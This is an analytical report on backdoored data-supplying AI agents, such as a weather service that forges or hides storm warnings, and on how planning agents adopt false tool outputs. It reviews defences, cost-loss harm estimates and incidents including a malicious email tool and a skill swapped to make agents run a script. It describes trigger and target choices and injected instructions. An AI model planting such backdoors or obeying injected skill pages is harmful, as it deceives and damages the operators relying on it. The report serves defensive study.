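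Only the reply to that particular question was false. The rows and all other calculations were accurate, so the agent could have checked a false average by asking for the sum and the count. Its instructions warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate, but it never completed such a query in the 96 runs with a repeated falsehood. The test used one small model limited to six requests per stage, so a stronger model might do better, but the result is consistent with a larger test by the same authors with repeated corruption. In 101 of the larger test's 1,572 runs, the agent made a fresh check and then gave the false answer anyway. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had returned corrupted data.

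A backdoor is much more like the repeated falsehood than the single one. Asking again may clear up a one-off error. But if the backdoor's trigger is an airport, asking the same supplier about that airport again repeats the trigger and may well produce the same forged warning, which then looks confirmed.

If the backdoor activates independently on each request that meets its condition, with attack success rate *s*, then a planner that repeats its question after a forged reply has a 1 − *s* chance of getting an honest one. That chance is 4% for a learned backdoor with a 96% success rate and zero for a coded rule. Even if the second reply were honest, the planner would have two contradictory forecasts from one supplier and no indication of which to use.

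Changing the question might help more than repeating it. A trigger tied to exact coordinates may not activate if the planner asks about the next town. But the attacker can widen the area that activates the trigger, and the planner would have to know what to change. Tao and Yin distinguish a check that retrieves data from the same source in a different way from one that uses a different upstream source. None of the 133 tasks in their original collection offered a different source, so the benchmark measures how agents recheck one source, not whether they would consult another.

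### Worse off than with no data

Most of these comparisons are between false data and true data. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds a third condition, in which the tool returns nothing useful and the agent must rely on what the model learned in training. Everything else stays the same, including the instructions and the number of steps allowed.

On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer's. GPT-4o, an older but much stronger model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. Accurate search results raised both models' scores, but misleading ones lowered them below what the models scored without search.

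However, the "misleading" results in that comparison were paragraphs from the wrong pages, so they were more unhelpful than deceptive. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests that it kept searching until it ran out of steps. Its low score does not show that it believed anything false. When the researchers instead gave Qwen plausible pages on related topics, it scored 9.5, still well below its score with no results.

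A smaller trial with a calculator is better evidence about forged figures. The calculator's answers were wrong by roughly 10%, and repeating a calculation gave the same wrong number. Qwen solved 83% of 100 school mathematics problems when the calculator was accurate, 52% when it gave no useful output and 14% when it gave wrong answers. A wind speed that was wrong by about 10% would look ordinary.

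Here too, the effect depended on whether the false results continued. When only the first search returned false data and later ones were accurate, Qwen's score recovered to 39.1. GPT-4o performed well after a single false result, and its performance collapsed only when the false results continued.

When a request meets the trigger, a company that buys forecasts would do better with no forecast, or with the average weather for the season. The supplier is honest and useful on all other requests, so a review could easily conclude that the service has been worth its price.

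### Prompts, labels, retries and training

All four groups tried to make agents less gullible. The table gives the main results and, where a measure has several versions, shows the one most relevant to a planning agent.

| Measure | Effect on false data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify replies that conflict with prior knowledge (Yang and colleagues) | Adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0% in web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code executor | Almost no loss of accuracy on honest data |
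| Instruction to compare replies with prior knowledge (Yang and colleagues) | Adoption fell from 75.4% to 67.6% in web search | Accuracy on honest search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9% |
| Label marking a search result as "low" reliability (Yang and colleagues) | Adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3% | Effect on honest results not reported |
| Training to prefer answers that resist false results (Yang and colleagues) | Adoption fell from 83.1% to 78.4% in the best case | Accuracy on honest results fell from 92.8% to 91.1% |
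| Second attempt (Tao and Yin) | Success rose from 89% to 100% after a single false reply, but was 0 of 48 when the falsehood persisted | Average time rose from 17 to 36 seconds |
| Warning that tools may be unreliable (Zhang and colleagues) | Score rose by 1.4 to 5.7 points | Effect on honest data not reported |
| Asking twice and rejecting replies that disagree (Zhang and colleagues) | Score changed by between +5.9 and −4.8 points, depending on the model | Extra queries, and a loss for one of the two models |

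The instruction to verify takes little effort and looks like the best trade-off, but it would protect against a false forecast less than the averages suggest. It requires the agent to look for further evidence if a reply conflicts with what the model knows or with the terms of the task, and a forged rain warning for an ordinary autumn day conflicts with neither. Yang and colleagues' sub-agent results support this. For papers that appeared after the models' training, adoption was 58.2% without the instruction and 58.3% with it.

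Telling the agent to compare a reply with its own knowledge further reduced adoption of false data, but it also led some models to reject true replies. One Qwen model's accuracy on honest search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. With a weather service, such suspicion would mean ignoring reports of real storms, which could easily do more damage than an occasional forged report.

Reliability labels had a surprisingly weak effect. Even when the instructions told agents to consider the label, they adopted about 70% of the false results marked "low", compared with 75% of those marked "high". Without that instruction, the labels made no statistically clear difference. A backdoored supplier would also mark its own forecasts as reliable, and an outside rater working from its record would probably agree, because almost all the answers in that record are honest.

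Yang and colleagues also tried several standard training methods on models small enough to retrain, with disappointing results. Training on examples of agents that resisted false results backfired in one of the three models tested, GPT-OSS-20B. Its adoption of false results rose from 68.8% to 78.6%, and its accuracy on honest data fell by about nine points. Rewarding correct answers preserved accuracy but reduced adoption in only one of the three models. The training sets contained only a few hundred questions or examples each, so a developer with more data and larger models might succeed.

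Zhang and colleagues had a program fetch two replies to each query and discard them if their wording differed too much. With Qwen, no false reply got through. But the simulation produced each reply separately, so two false replies were unlikely to match. A backdoor that returned the same false reply both times would pass the test.

Their results also show that even with a perfect detector, an agent that rejects a reply needs another source for the answer. When 70% of the replies were false, the check raised Qwen's success by 50 percentage points on questions it could answer without the tool. On the rest, success fell by about 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A planner has almost nothing in memory to replace a rejected forecast, so rejection helps only if the operator has decided what should happen next.

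Writing out its reasoning seems to protect an agent somewhat. When Kaynar and colleagues had their agents skip this step, wrong answers based on incomplete data rose from 38% to 52% of runs. An instruction never to invent values did not help in these cases because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing. A second, stronger model that monitored the agent reduced such answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and added an average of 6.4 model calls per run across all the tasks. The monitor stepped in after error messages, which the incomplete data did not trigger.

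### What a planner should do with a forecast

An agent that abandons a correct sum for a wrong one has made a mistake, but an agent that accepts a false forecast may not have. A planner can't know tomorrow's weather from memory, so it has no right answer for the false one to override, and on nearly every day the operator wants it to accept what the supplier sends. An agent with an adoption rate of zero would be useless for planning. The override rates above therefore don't apply to weather. From the adoption rates, we can infer that a planner would probably accept a forged forecast, but not whether it would be unreasonable to do so.

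A better standard is whether the agent relies on its supplier to the right degree. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a benchmark of how models work with imperfect partners, uses this standard. It specifies how the partner produces its answers, what feedback the agent sees and what penalty each choice carries, then compares the agent's behaviour with a calculated reference policy.

The same reasoning can be applied to the weather agent with a little arithmetic. Let *q* be the probability that a rain warning is false, *L* the loss from cancelling a flight needlessly, *d* the probability that a check would expose a false warning, and *c* the cost of the check. If an exposed warning saves the whole loss and the check raises no false alarms, checking pays when

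*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a needless cancellation costs $40,000, and a $2 forecast from an unrelated supplier would expose a false warning nine times in ten. Checking is worthwhile if more than about one warning in 18,000 is false. Ordinary forecasting errors alone make false warnings more common than that, though a second forecaster may share some of those errors. If the agent instead asks the same backdoored supplier again, the chance of exposing a false warning is close to zero, and even a very cheap check is a waste of money.

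Estimating *q* is harder, because a backdoor makes a supplier's record misleading. Suppose the trigger covers one of the 200 airports that the imaginary customer asks about every day. Leaving aside honest errors, the supplier would be right 99.5% of the time, even though every forecast for that airport was false. An attacker can choose the airport where a cancellation costs most. The planner should therefore base its decision to check more on the size of the possible loss than on the supplier's average accuracy.

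A planner that checks data only before expensive steps can catch a forged storm report, because cancelling a flight is unusual and expensive enough to prompt a second look. It can miss a forged report of clear skies, because leaving on schedule doesn't look like a step that needs checking until the aircraft or truck is already in the storm. To catch both, the planner would have to treat departure as a decision that needs evidence.

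It is still unknown whether today's agents would seek independent evidence before such a step, but two studies suggest they may not. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents rarely repeated a call that had returned plausible data, and Tao and Yin found that theirs never completed an alternative query when the falsehood persisted. Yang and colleagues did see agents make more calls when replies were false, especially with the code executor, where the agents had some means of noticing. But those agents only had to produce an answer, and a wrong one had no consequences for them. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would buy a second forecast from another company for $2 after being told that cancelling a flight would cost $40,000.

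## When does a false report become operational harm?

A false forecast does operational harm only if it changes a decision, and the harm depends on how much worse that decision is than the one an honest forecast would have led to. Weather economists calculate this with a simple model that has roots in a 1922 paper by Ångström. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains the model using forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

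### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that cancelling a flight costs *C*, whatever the weather turns out to be. Flying costs nothing extra in good weather, but if a storm hits, the company loses *L*. If the probability of a storm is *p*, flying loses *p* × *L* on average. Cancelling is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, it is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 10%. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) points out that the loss can include human suffering as well as money, although applying the rule still requires a number for it. Forecasters use the same cost-loss model to judge AI weather systems, including Google's (*GenCast*, 2023) and one that predicts extreme rain (*MW-Nowcast*, 2026).

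An example with invented figures shows how much a false forecast can cost. Cancelling a flight costs $60,000, and a storm that hits the flight costs $300,000, so the planning agent should cancel when the risk exceeds 20%. The last column of the table gives the expected cost of the planner's decision minus that of the better decision.

| True risk of a storm | Reported risk | Decision | Expected extra cost |
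|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | Cancels | $45,000 |
| 80% | 5% | Flies | $180,000 |
| 18% | 22% | Cancels | $6,000 |
| 40% | 80% | Cancels, as it should | $0 |
| 5% | 15% | Flies, as it should | $0 |

In the first row, flying would have lost an expected $15,000, so spending $60,000 to cancel wastes $45,000. In the second, flying loses an expected $240,000, which is $180,000 more than cancelling. The last two reports are false but harmless, because the reported risk is on the same side of the threshold as the true risk.

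A suppressed warning can cost more than a forged one. A needless cancellation wastes at most *C*, here $60,000, while flying when a storm is certain costs *L* − *C* more than cancelling, here $240,000. The gap widens as precautions get cheaper relative to the loss. Richardson cites estimates of *C*/*L* between 0.01 and 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and of 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At those ratios, the worst suppressed warning costs between 7 and 99 times as much as the worst forged one. The worst forged warning costs more only where a precaution costs more than half the loss it prevents.

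A false storm warning costs less than a hidden storm, but it is easier to arrange. An attacker who sets a backdoor for a particular date can forge a storm that day whatever the weather, but can hide a storm only if there is one. If the true risk is 80% on 10 days a year and 5% on the rest, the attacker has 355 chances to waste $45,000 by forging a storm and 10 chances to waste $180,000 by hiding one.

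The comparison also changes if the alternative is no forecast at all. Palmer and Richardson say that a user who knows only the long-run frequency of bad weather should always take the precaution if that frequency exceeds *C*/*L*, and otherwise never take it. If storms hit one flight in ten and the threshold is 20%, a company without forecasts would always fly. A supplier that hides every storm leaves the company no worse off than it would be without forecasts, but one that reports storms that don't exist leaves it worse off.

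Small lies do limited damage to a planner that applies the rule correctly. A false report changes the decision only if it moves the reported risk across the threshold, so a lie of 4 percentage points can cost at most 4% of *L*, or $12,000 here. This limit no longer holds if the operator has set the wrong threshold. Suppose the planner cancels only above 40%, although the costs justify cancelling above 20%. If the true risk is 41% and the report says 39%, the planner lets the flight go, at an expected extra cost of $63,000.

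The rule applies to a planner that minimizes average cost over many flights and can put a number on every loss. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost one aircraft should cancel at a lower risk than the rule's threshold. A planner may also receive a warning of heavy rain with no probability, as in the example of the backdoored weather agent. It then has little basis for weighing the risk and may cancel whenever a warning arrives.

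### How often false messages change the outcome

The cost-loss rule gives the loss from a changed decision but not how often a false message changes one. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured this for teams of agents doing simulated work. It uses 975 pairs of tasks, 195 in each of five fields: healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The two tasks in a pair have the same goal, roles, tools and starting facts, but in the malicious version one participant changes something it legitimately controls, such as its description of itself or the answer it returns.

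The tasks ran over three protocols: A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). ANP lets agents find and call each other without a central authority, while BCS routes messages through a central service. Across the three protocols and three models, there were 5,850 runs. Each task involved 3 to 11 agents, which could check evidence, use tools and reject what they received.

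Liu and colleagues report two rates, which in simplified form are:

- local success rate = P(the attack achieves its immediate aim | both versions of the task finish)
- consequence rate = P(the attack changes the outcome of the task | it achieved its immediate aim)

The local success rate was often 90% or more, but the consequence rate ranged from 7.1% to 100%, depending on the protocol, the model and the kind of attack. A high local success rate was therefore a poor predictor of harm. Attacks that misdirected messages over BCS achieved their immediate aim in only 48% to 67% of runs, but they changed the outcome every time they succeeded.

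The kind of attack most similar to a forged forecast is what Liu and colleagues call "content authority", in which an agent gives outside content more weight than it deserves, for instance by treating a participant's claim as an established fact. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Protocol | Local success rate | Consequence rate |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 98.1% to 99.9% | 88.9% to 91.7% |
| ANP | 89.1% to 97.3% | 7.1% to 19.4% |
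| BCS | 78.7% to 100% | 47.5% to 98.7% |

These attacks counted as local successes as soon as their content reached the other agent. The consequence rate therefore already includes the agent's decision to believe the content, and multiplying that rate by an adoption rate would count the decision twice.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ANP's rates are so low because the protocol verifies who sent a message without giving its content any authority, so later agents look for evidence before relying on it. But A2A's signatures also establish only where something came from, so this explanation doesn't account for most of the difference between the two protocols.

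A forged forecast over ANP would also probably not fail as often. In many of the attacks, a participant oversteps its role, for example by claiming to approve something it has no right to approve. An agent can catch that by checking whether the sender has the authority. A weather agent has the authority to issue forecasts, so the same check would not expose a false one.

One finance case shows how a false answer can do harm even when every other part of the system works properly. A company must decide whether to pay a supplier at its old bank account or a new one. The payment agent follows a fixed rule of switching accounts only if another service reports the change as verified and authorized. In the honest version, the coordinating agent queries the service that holds the real records. That service reports that verification is still pending, so the payment agent keeps the old account. In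 the malicious version, another participant advertises itself as the right service to query. The coordinator selects it and passes on its answer, "verified", and the payment agent prepares to use the new account. Similarly, a planner that cancels a flight because of a forged storm report would be following its rule correctly.

Liu and colleagues classify that case as an identity attack because the attacker uses deception to get chosen. Identity attacks over A2A had consequence rates of 84.9% to 87.5%. An attacker using a backdoored supplier can skip this step because the customer has already chosen the supplier for good reasons.

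The study gives no separate results for logistics, and its five-field averages may be a poor guide to them. Only finance has its own figures, which come from the baseline for a test of a protective guard. The finance figure for content authority over A2A is 86.7%, close to the same model's five-field average of 90.5%. But for attacks that reuse outdated messages over BCS, the finance figure is 16.7%, while the average is 93.2%.

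The threat model also excludes supply-chain attacks, so it does not cover an honest operator whose model or software someone else has poisoned. It does cover a malicious operator that answers falsely, since that operator is a legitimate participant abusing its role. No attack in the benchmark depended on a hidden trigger, so the rates apply only to what happens after a backdoor activates. The harm was simulated, and a model of the same kind as the agents judged many of the outcomes, so the agents and the judge may have made the same mistakes.

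Even with these limits, the range matters for estimating losses. If acting on a forged storm report wastes an expected $45,000, the expected loss per forgery is $40,500 at a consequence rate of 90% and $4,500 at a rate of 10%.

### Altered weather data in electricity grids

Electricity companies depended on outside weather data long before AI agents existed. Demand rises and falls with the temperature, so grid operators feed weather forecasts, often from online services, into programs that predict tomorrow's demand, then use the predictions to decide which power stations to start. Researchers have simulated every step from a false temperature to a power cut. Nobody appears to have done the same for agents and flights.

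*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019), an early study, trained three forecasting models on Swiss electricity demand and weather data from 2015 to 2017. With unaltered temperatures, the forecasts were wrong by 1.5% to 1.7% on average. Altering the temperatures by up to 4°F raised the error to between 9% and 13%, though the altered temperature curves still looked similar to the real ones.

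They then gave the forecasts to the operator of a simulated grid with seven generators. The day before, the operator chose which generators to run, with a reserve of 3% of expected demand. On the day, it had to meet the real demand with those generators. When the false temperatures made demand look too high, the operator ran more generators than it needed and wasted money. Making demand look too low was more harmful, because the operator left off generators it needed and had to cut off some customers on 27% to 31% of days, depending on the method of attack.

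These results show that a few degrees can matter, but they don't show how likely a blackout is in Switzerland. The simulated grid was far simpler than a real one. The attacker also tailored the false temperatures to the forecasting model, by querying it or by training a similar one. A weather supplier that altered its data without tailoring the changes to the model would probably cause smaller errors.

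In later work, a larger error did not always do more damage. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) examines factories that save money by using more electricity when it is cheap. One program predicts the next day's hourly prices from forecasts of wind power, solar power and demand, and a second schedules production around those predictions. The researchers falsified the inputs in two ways. One attack made the predicted prices as wrong as possible, which tended to raise or lower them for the whole day. The other tried to invert the predicted price curve so that expensive hours looked cheap.

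The first attack produced errors two to three times as large as the second but cost the factories much less. If every hour looks $20 more expensive, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest, and the factory keeps its schedule. Swapping cheap and expensive hours makes the factory buy electricity at the wrong time. Similarly, if a planner has to send a convoy on one of three days, a forecast that makes all three look worse by the same amount doesn't change which day it chooses.

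When Kortmann and Cramer kept the changes to the prices small enough that a person would probably not notice them, the factories retained about 90% of their savings. Only much larger changes wiped out the savings, and the most flexible factories then lost the most because they rearranged more of their production to follow the false prices. Every schedule still had to complete the day's production, which limited the damage to higher electricity costs.

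### What makes the harm larger

The cost-loss rule treats each decision as separate and gives it a fixed cost, but real operations depend on each other, so a modest error can cause a large loss.

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates recovery from a blackout, when a grid has little spare capacity. Faults had split a test network into four sections, and the operator reconnected each in stages, using demand forecasts based partly on outside weather data. In one section, altering four weather readings made the second stage fail, which left 81% of the demand there without power. Another section recovered fully despite the attack, possibly because it had more reserve capacity.

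Timing mattered as much as the size of the error. In the first stage, the section that later failed had an error of 21 kilowatts, which its generators could absorb. In the second stage, the real demand was 2,844 kilowatts instead of the predicted 2,822, an error of less than 1%. This caused the failure because the generators could no longer raise their output fast enough. The planned order of reconnection was the same as with unmanipulated data, so an operator reviewing it would have seen nothing unusual.

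An airline with a spare aircraft can absorb a needless cancellation in a similar way. If it has no spare, the cancelled flight's aircraft and crew may be in the wrong city for the next three flights, and cancelling then costs much more than the $60,000 in the example. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the cost-loss model to losses that build on each other, and finds that the estimated value of a forecast depends heavily on how those losses are counted.

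**Irreversible actions.** A false report does less harm if the planner gets correct information while it can still reverse its decision. Suppose the company can reinstate a cancelled flight for $5,000 until two hours before departure. If an accurate observation arrives by then, the forged storm report costs $5,000 instead of $45,000. If the planner has already released the crew and refunded the passengers, the observation comes too late. In the study by Chen and colleagues, customers lost power partly because the operator had to choose its generators a day ahead and could not start others once the real demand appeared.

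The effects of a suppressed warning are particularly hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a plane that has already flown into a storm, and a truck on a flooded road may be unable to turn around.

Human approval can delay an irreversible step, but the step may still go ahead without review. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes systems that carry out an action automatically if nobody responds in time. An action submitted for approval on a Friday with a two-hour limit could run before anyone reviews it on Monday. The paper recommends rejecting unanswered requests by default. This default can be unsafe for weather decisions, because rejecting a cancellation means that the flight departs, which is more dangerous than cancelling it if the storm is real.

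When companies share a supplier, its errors affect all of them at once. Suppose 50 companies each use a different weather supplier, and each supplier is wrong about a certain airport on 1% of days, independently of the others. An average of 0.5 companies get a false forecast each day, and the chance that all 50 get one on the same day is practically zero. If they all use one supplier with the same error rate, the average is the same, but all 50 get a false forecast on about 1% of days.

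Companies with different suppliers may still depend on the same underlying data. Satellites provide nearly 90% of the observations that go into weather models, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. In the paper's simulation, an attack hid Cyclone Amphan from a forecast. The same method could also make a forecast show extreme weather that isn't coming. The attacker would need detailed knowledge of the forecasting model and a way to tamper with its inputs, so this is far harder than adding a rule to a weather agent. But every company that relied on the forecast would receive the same error.

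When many companies act on the same false report, the total harm can exceed the sum of their separate losses. If 50 companies each cancel one flight, at the $45,000 per flight in the cost-loss example, the total is $2.25 million. That assumes each can rebook its freight at the usual price, which is unlikely if the other 49 are trying to do the same. Planners avoiding a falsely reported storm could also send all their trucks down the same alternative road.

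If hundreds of factories moved production into the same hour because it was falsely reported as cheap, their combined demand could push up the real price of electricity and strain the grid. None of the experiments measured this effect. Kortmann and Cramer modelled a single factory of about one megawatt, too small to affect the price, and *Agent-Canary-Mas* follows one team of agents on one task at a time.

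**Lost trust.** Forged warnings can also do harm later, if people or agents stop obeying real ones. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate to the cost-loss model. If a planner obeys a share *r* of its warnings, the expected cost of a warning is

*r* × *C* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*

With the invented figures and a true storm risk of 80%, the company pays $60,000 per warning if its planner always obeys. If repeated false alarms lead the operator to ignore half of the warnings, the expected cost rises to $150,000 per warning. The extra $90,000 is twice what each forged warning wasted, and the company would keep paying it after the supplier removed the backdoor.

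## Has anything like this happened outside the laboratory?

No public report seems to describe the whole chain, in which a triggered backdoor makes a data-supplying agent return false data, a planning agent relies on it, and a real operation is harmed. Parts of the chain have happened separately. In 2025, a tool that agents used to send email began copying the messages to the tool's author. In 2026, a security company changed the instructions behind a tool that, by the company's count, reached about 26,000 agents. The same year, a temperature sensor at a Paris airport gave two strange readings that won people bets, and the French weather service alleges tampering.

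| Case | Did a trusted source change? | Trigger | False data | Automatic response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool, 2025 | Yes | None | None | None | Leaked emails |
| Security company's test, 2026 | Yes | None | None, but hostile instructions | Agents ran a script | Harmless by design |
| Paris sensor, 2026 | Probably, through tampering | Two chosen evenings | Two temperature spikes | Bets paid out | Losses for other bettors |

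### What the lack of reports tells us

An attack with a forged forecast could easily happen without becoming public, because the airline would probably assume the forecast was an honest error and not investigate. Even if it found a backdoor, it might prefer not to tell its customers.

Suppose that *n* attacks have taken place, and that each has an independent probability *d* of being recognized and published. Then

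P(no public report) = (1 − *d*)^*n*

If each attack has a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that ten attacks all stay secret is about one in a thousand. If each has a 2% chance, the chance that all ten stay secret is 82%, and it would take about 150 attacks to bring that down to 5%. Nobody knows the real chance of an attack becoming public, and these figures assume that attacks are exposed independently, whereas a single investigation might expose many attacks by one supplier. Still, the lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a wave of crude attacks, but poor evidence against a few careful ones.

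The attacks may also be rare. The protocols that connect planning agents to outside suppliers are only about two years old, so attackers have had few chances to exploit them. Theft is an easier way to make money, since a thief can use or sell a stolen password immediately, whereas an attacker who forges a forecast makes money only by gaining from somebody else's bad decision.

### The email tool postmark-mcp

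Postmark, an email-sending service, publishes an MCP server that lets AI assistants send messages through it. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company published a copy called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the case, 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Messages still went out as intended, and nothing the agent could see revealed the extra recipient.

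The Hacker News reported that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so the package was clean for about two days. Koi presents this as a case of trust built up and then abused, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but users must have trusted this package for reasons other than a long record. It had a familiar name and code copied from the official version, and its developer used his real name and maintained 31 other packages. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether an attacker would be patient enough to run an honest service for a year.

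The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied a day, based on a figure of 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those downloads were presumably of clean versions, and some people who download a package never use it.

Postmark-mcp shows that the operator of a tool can hide a malicious change in a routine update, and that agents will keep using the tool. It had no selective trigger, because it copied every user's messages, and it did not give the agents false information to act on. The lack of a trigger made the attack easier to confirm, because any user could search their email logs for the developer's address. If the tool had copied only one company's messages, almost all other users would have found nothing in their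 logs.

The package also ran on the users' own machines, so outsiders could read its code. Koi's software flagged the change in version 1.0.16, and its researchers then found the line responsible. Outsiders cannot inspect new versions of a weather agent that runs on its operator's servers.

When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies already on users' machines kept forwarding email. The operator of a remote weather agent could remove a backdoor for every customer at once, which would stop the harm sooner but also remove the evidence.

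### A tool that changed after installation

Many agents can load *skills*, which are bundles of instructions for a particular job. An agent follows a skill roughly as if the user had written it. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described an experiment in which the security company AIR published a skill, promoted it and changed what it did after people had installed it.

AIR presented the skill as a way to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. It submitted the skill to a well-known collection of 156 skills, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which are endorsements from users of the code-sharing site GitHub, and the new skill appeared to have them too. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

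The skill's files were harmless, but they sent the agent for setup to a website that looked like Google's and belonged to AIR. At first the address led to Google's real documentation, and the skill passed every security scanner that AIR tried. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

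AIR used those messages to count the agents it had reached. If the count is right, about 26,000 agents obeyed the changed instructions, which would be stronger evidence than a count of downloads or installations. However, the figure comes from AIR alone, and The Hacker News points out that the company was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time. The method is better established, because another security company, Trail of Bits, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and criminals had been hosting harmful instructions outside their skills for months.

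Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* summarizes AIR's own account, *The Story of Skills*, and concludes that a skill includes every outside page it sends an agent to read. Ory has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a product that checks an agent's actions before they run, but the conclusion follows from how the experiment worked.

Many skills have this weakness even though their authors meant no harm. AIR later counted more than 17,800 public add-ons for agents, with 6.7 million installations, that relied on outside sources of instructions it considered untrusted. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by one of AIR's investors, describes a second experiment, in which AIR found 925 skills that fetched material from web addresses nobody owned any longer. AIR registered the addresses and gained control of about 134,000 agents.

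Here AIR did not have to write a tool or persuade anyone to install it. A weather agent with no backdoor could be exposed in the same way if it collected readings from a station whose web address had lapsed, because whoever registered the address could then supply the readings.

AIR's payload was an instruction, so the experiment is an example of prompt injection rather than false data. AIR also changed the page for everybody, with no trigger to select a victim. But the timing problem is worse for a weather service than for a skill. A cautious company can keep an approved copy of a skill and the pages it refers to, and refuse all changes. It can't do that with forecasts, because it needs new ones, and each is produced after the company's last inspection of the supplier.

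### How common malicious tools are

The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories during the first half of 2026. The number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to more than 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*).

By the end of the period, about one skill in 300 was malicious. A company that installed 20 skills at random would have a 6% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Companies don't choose at random, and a careful one would face less risk, although AIR's experiment suggests that choosing popular skills is not much of a safeguard.

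The total number of skills was also growing quickly, so the fivefold rise does not necessarily mean that the repositories became more dangerous. Live in the Future's *900,000 AI Skills. 3,000 Are Malicious. One Vendor Is Scanning* reports that the total grew 13-fold in six months. If that is right and covers the same period, the malicious share fell by more than half.

ESET's count could overstate or understate the danger to ordinary users. Some of the malicious skills are tools that criminals offer to other criminals, rather than attempts to trick unsuspecting users. The count might also miss a skill like AIR's, which combines harmless files with a web page that can be changed. The Hacker News mentions research in which scanners often disagreed about which skills were malicious.

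A more basic problem is that ESET counted skills, which are packages that users install. A data-supplying agent often runs on somebody else's servers, where no scanner can reach it. The abilities Palmer lists include stealing data, running malware, overriding the user's instructions and subtly altering an agent's behaviour. Altered behaviour might include bad planning, but the report gives no example of a skill that returned false facts. There is still no estimate of how many remote suppliers contain backdoors.

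Live in the Future describes a January 2026 post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that warned of a malicious skill posing as a weather tool. According to the post, the skill read the user's stored passwords and keys and sent them to an outside website. It was one of 286 skills in a public collection. The warning came from an AI agent's account, so this is thin evidence. Even if the warning is accurate, the skill stole credentials and apparently didn't falsify any forecasts.

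### The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle

In the Paris case, money changed hands because of weather data, though no AI agent was involved. Polymarket is a website where people bet on real events, including the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. In April 2026, it settled those bets using readings from a station that Météo-France, the national weather service, ran at Charles de Gaulle airport.

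Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives the fullest account. The readings jumped by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April and about 5°C on the evening of 15 April, and each jump set the day's highest temperature. On 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike.

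One trader had bet $119 on a higher temperature that day and made a profit of $21,398, odds that implied a little over half a percent chance of winning. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports winnings of $14,000 on 6 April, while Euronews (2026) reports almost €30,000. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million.

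Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the service then filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging that someone had tampered with an automated data processing system. People on internet forums suggested that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed how it happened.

*Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), from France's gambling regulator, ANJ, is the latest public account of the investigation. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened the investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the national police office for cybercrime. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling. It also criticized the site for not checking the identities of its French and European users, which presumably makes the winners harder to find. There seems to be no public report of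 an arrest. Tampering is therefore still an allegation, although the spikes at a single station and the well-timed bets strengthen it considerably.

If the allegation is true, the case resembles a backdoored supplier in two ways. First, the source was reliable on ordinary days and wrong on the evenings when a wrong reading paid, although a person seems to have chosen the moment, not a hidden trigger. Second, the payment followed from a fixed rule. Polymarket's rule worked correctly but depended on one station, and Euronews notes that other sources showed different temperatures on 6 April.

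This rule was easy to exploit because it used the day's maximum temperature. A half-hour spike of 4°C raises the day's average by less than 0.1°C, but it can set the maximum, and later correct readings can't lower it. A planning agent has the same weakness if it cancels a flight whenever any one report exceeds a limit.

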